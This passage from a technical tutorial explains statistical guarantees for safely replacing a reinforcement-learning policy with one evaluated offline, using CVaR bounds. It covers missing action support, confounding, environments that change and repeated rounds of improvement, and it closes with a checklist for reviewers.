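| 80 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

According to these estimates, the candidate dominates the old policy and has a 10% CVaR of 40. It actually returns 0 in 15% of episodes, so its true 10% CVaR is 0.

A test of means would avoid this mistake by rejecting the candidate. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates the mean when the log lacks some of the candidate's actions, and here it gives 28 instead of 56. The estimated mean counts the missing episodes as returns of 0, while the estimated F counts them as never having low returns. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the expected reward on the missing actions determines the error in the mean. The error in F(x) is the probability that the candidate takes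 a missing action and gets a return of at most x.

The average importance weight should be close to 1, so the 0.5 here is easy to spot. Smaller gaps are harder to detect. If the candidate picks D 10% of the time and C otherwise, it returns 0 in 3% of episodes, more than the old policy's 2%. The average weight is then 0.90, with a standard error of 0.06 over 1,000 episodes, so the shortfall could be chance. A safer check is to add up, in each logged situation, the candidate's probability of taking actions that the old policy never takes. This requires the old policy itself, because the log stores probabilities only for the actions that were taken.

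The analyst can also switch to the estimator that subtracts the weighted share of returns above x from 1. This estimator is less precise at low returns, but it counts the missing weight as bad outcomes. At x = 0 it gives 0.5, so the candidate fails.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) extracts some information from the log of a fixed policy even if that policy never takes some actions in some situations. It uses situations near which the policy takes both actions. If a clinic gives a drug only above a blood pressure of 160, patients just above and just below that cutoff are similar and can be compared. The log still has no data on how the drug affects a patient at 120.

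Even when the old policy has full support, its log may be missing some actions. If the old policy took D once in 10,000 episodes on average, about 90% of logs with 1,000 episodes would contain no D.

### Estimated probabilities and hidden reasons

The confidence band loses its guarantee when the analyst has to estimate the action probabilities, for example when doctors made the decisions. The estimate of F still approaches the truth as the log grows if the records contain everything the doctors used to decide, but it may not if they leave something out.

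Suppose 10% of patients are frail, and B returns 0 for all of them and 80 for everyone else, which matches B's overall figures. The doctors notice frailty but don't record it, and they give B to 22% of the other patients and 2% of the frail ones. B's overall share is still 20%, so the analyst gives every B episode a weight of 5. Frail patients who got B make up 0.2% of the log, so the estimated share of zeros under "always B" is 5 × 0.002 = 1%, while the true share is 10%. The estimated 10% CVaR of "always B" is 72, compared with about 39 for the old policy, but its true CVaR is 0.

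With the doctors' actual probabilities, the frail patients' episodes would get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and 50 × 0.002 gives the correct 10%. Recorded probabilities therefore protect against hidden factors, unlike estimated ones.

The analyst can't detect the error from the log, but can calculate how wrong the weights would have to be to change the result. "Always B" fails the CVaR criterion if its share of zeros exceeds 5.1%, so acceptance is justified only if the true weights on the zeros are less than about five times the estimated ones. Someone who knows the clinic can judge whether the doctors avoided B for some patients strongly enough to make the weights that wrong.

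*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) deals with hidden factors and a change of setting together. It gives the example of medical records that omit clinical context, where a learned policy may copy the withdrawal of treatment that goes with a move to comfort care. The method combines several datasets with extra variables, such as instruments, which influence the action but affect the outcome only through it. Under assumptions about how the variables are related, the guarantee limits how far the learned policy falls below the best one, but it doesn't compare the learned policy with the old one.

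### Bounds that fail more often than δ

Thomas and colleagues warn that the t-test and the bootstrap can have error rates above δ. In their trials with a long upper tail, the t-test's bounds were conservative, but those were lower bounds on a mean. A distributional test needs an upper bound on F, and there the same skew makes the t-test's bound too low when a log happens to contain few bad outcomes, because the estimate and the sample variance are then both small.

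The table shows how often a 95% t-test bound on the probability of at least one zero in an episode of "always B" falls below the true value. This should happen 5% of the time.

| Test episodes | One decision per episode | Two decisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 12% |

The 47% is the share of logs in which no episode picked B twice and got a zero. In those logs the bound is 0.

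An analyst can check an approximate bound by simulating thousands of logs from a model with known probabilities and counting the failures.

### Environments that change

All these bounds assume that future episodes come from the same environment as the logged ones. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. Their simulated recommender system offered one of five items to a user whose interest in each item changed over time, at different speeds. The log contained 1,000 episodes of random recommendations, and the new policy was nearly optimal for episode 1,001.

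When interests stayed constant, the ordinary 95% band approximately contained the true future distribution. When interests changed, it did not, and it was far off when they changed quickly. These results come from graphs averaged over 30 trials, and the paper doesn't report how often the band failed. The policy in the experiment had an unrealistic advantage because it suited future interests, which a learner can't observe. A learner with only the log would tend to choose items that were popular in the past, so its bounds would more often be too optimistic.

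One of the paper's two repairs is to assume that F moves by at most ε at any return and to widen the band by ε on each side. If the band contained the old F, the widened band contains the new one. When the change is sudden, ε can't be estimated from the log, so the user has to choose it, and even small values can weaken the guarantee substantially. Suppose the user knows both past distributions exactly. With ε = 0.01, "always C" could return 0 in 1% of episodes, so its guaranteed 10% CVaR drops from 40 to 36, while the old policy's could rise from 32 to 36. "Always C" only just passes, and it fails at any larger ε.

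The other repair is to forecast F:

1. For each key point κ, compute w × 1{G ≤ κ} for every logged episode. Each value is an unbiased estimate of F(κ) at the time of that episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these values against the episode number, and extend it to the future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the fitting errors at random, fit the curve again, and repeat many times. The spread of the forecasts gives a confidence interval. Statisticians call this the wild bootstrap.

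In the experiment, the forecast band was more accurate than the ordinary band whenever interests changed. It widened as the changes grew, and it was also wider than the ordinary band when interests stayed constant. Its intervals are approximate.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues had already built such a forecast into an acceptance test for mean return (*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, 2020). On a similar recommender task with δ = 5%, they measured how often each method deployed a policy worse than the existing one, averaged over many hyperparameter settings.

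| Speed of change | Test that assumes no change | Test on the forecast | Forecast without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test failed most often when the environment changed slowly. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast changes make returns more variable and so widen the confidence intervals, which leads the ordinary test to keep the old policy more often. The forecasting test's failure rate stayed near 5% but went slightly over it. The forecasting test also improved more on the old policy at every speed of change except 0, where the ordinary test did better.

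Forecasting doesn't work when the change is sudden, such as when a robot is damaged or gets a new sensor. It also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. If bacteria became resistant because a new policy prescribed an antibiotic more often, a trend from the old policy's records would not predict the resistance.

Users can instead keep the old policy running on a small random share of episodes, which gives a comparison under current conditions. They can also set an alarm for too many episodes that return 0. If an accepted policy should return 0 in at most 2% of episodes, an alarm set at 30 zeros per 1,000 episodes goes off by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate doubles to 4%, the alarm goes off about 96% of the time.

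### Many rounds of improvement

Even when every assumption holds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can grow over repeated rounds. If each round accepts a bad policy with probability at most δ, the chance of at least one bad acceptance in k rounds is at most kδ. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gave the limit as min{1, 2δ}, which Thomas (2017) corrected to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the limits would be 40% and 64%, but the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether these lower limits apply.

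A user who wants to limit the total chance of error to 5% over ten rounds can set δ to 0.5% in each, which takes roughly 77% more data per test than a δ of 5%. If the number of rounds is unknown, the user can set δ to 0.05/(k(k + 1)) in round k. These values add up to less than 5% over any number of rounds, but δ is only 0.045% by the tenth.

Tolerances also add up, even if no test ever makes a mistake. Suppose the 10% CVaR may fall by 2 points per round, and each accepted policy becomes the next standard. If every round picks the policy with the highest mean that passes, the example develops like this:

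| Rounds | 10% CVaR | Share of B | Mean return | Episodes that return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old policy) | 32 | 20% | 55.6 | 2% |
| 1 | 30 | 25% | 60.0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 22 | 45% | 63.2 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 12 | 70% | 67.2 | 7% |
| 16 | 0 | 100% | 72.0 | 10% |

After 16 rounds the procedure reaches "always B", a policy it would have rejected in the first round. The mean return rises in every round, so a manager who watches only the mean sees steady progress.

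Small losses can add up even when each one is within the accepted tolerance, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with two accuracy measures, the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. The tolerance was 5 points, so every update was acceptable compared with the one before. But each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and a rule that compared updates only with the last approved version ended with software that was clearly worse on both.

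Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version, and kept a budget for wrong approvals over time, prevented the decline, but such rules can slow progress. In a second simulation, where updates alternately got better and worse, the rule that compared updates only with the last version had the best average accuracy because it tested less strictly. A rule that compared updates only with the original version did worst because it didn't protect later gains.

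In the example, a fixed floor of 30 for the 10% CVaR would stop the share of B at 25%, however many rounds follow.

### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing a claimed distributional guarantee can ask for:

- **The criterion and its date.** The user should have fixed α, the tolerance and the range of returns before anyone saw the test data.
- **The exact policy tested.** Added noise, rounding or a safety filter makes the deployed policy a different one.
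- **The number of bad episodes behind the tail estimate.** Count only test episodes with non-zero weight. If there are only a handful, the result depends mostly on assumptions.
- **The source of G_min.** It should come from the definition of the reward or from knowledge of the environment, not from the lowest logged return.
- **The average and largest weights, and the candidate's probability of taking actions the old policy never took.**
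- **The origin of the action probabilities.** If the analyst estimated them, ask how large an error would reverse the decision.
- **The type of bound.** For an approximate bound, ask for its simulated error rate as an upper bound on F, at the same sample size and episode length.
- **The dates of the log and a list of what has changed since.** If the analyst widened the band, ask who chose ε and why.
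- **Every test run on these data, including failed ones,** with the δ for each and confirmation that the test episodes played no part in choosing the candidate.
- **The standard of comparison.** If it is a recently accepted policy, ask for a comparison with the original one and the total tolerance used so far.
- **The rule for going back.** It should name the outcome that triggers a return to the old policy, the person who decides, and how long the switch takes.
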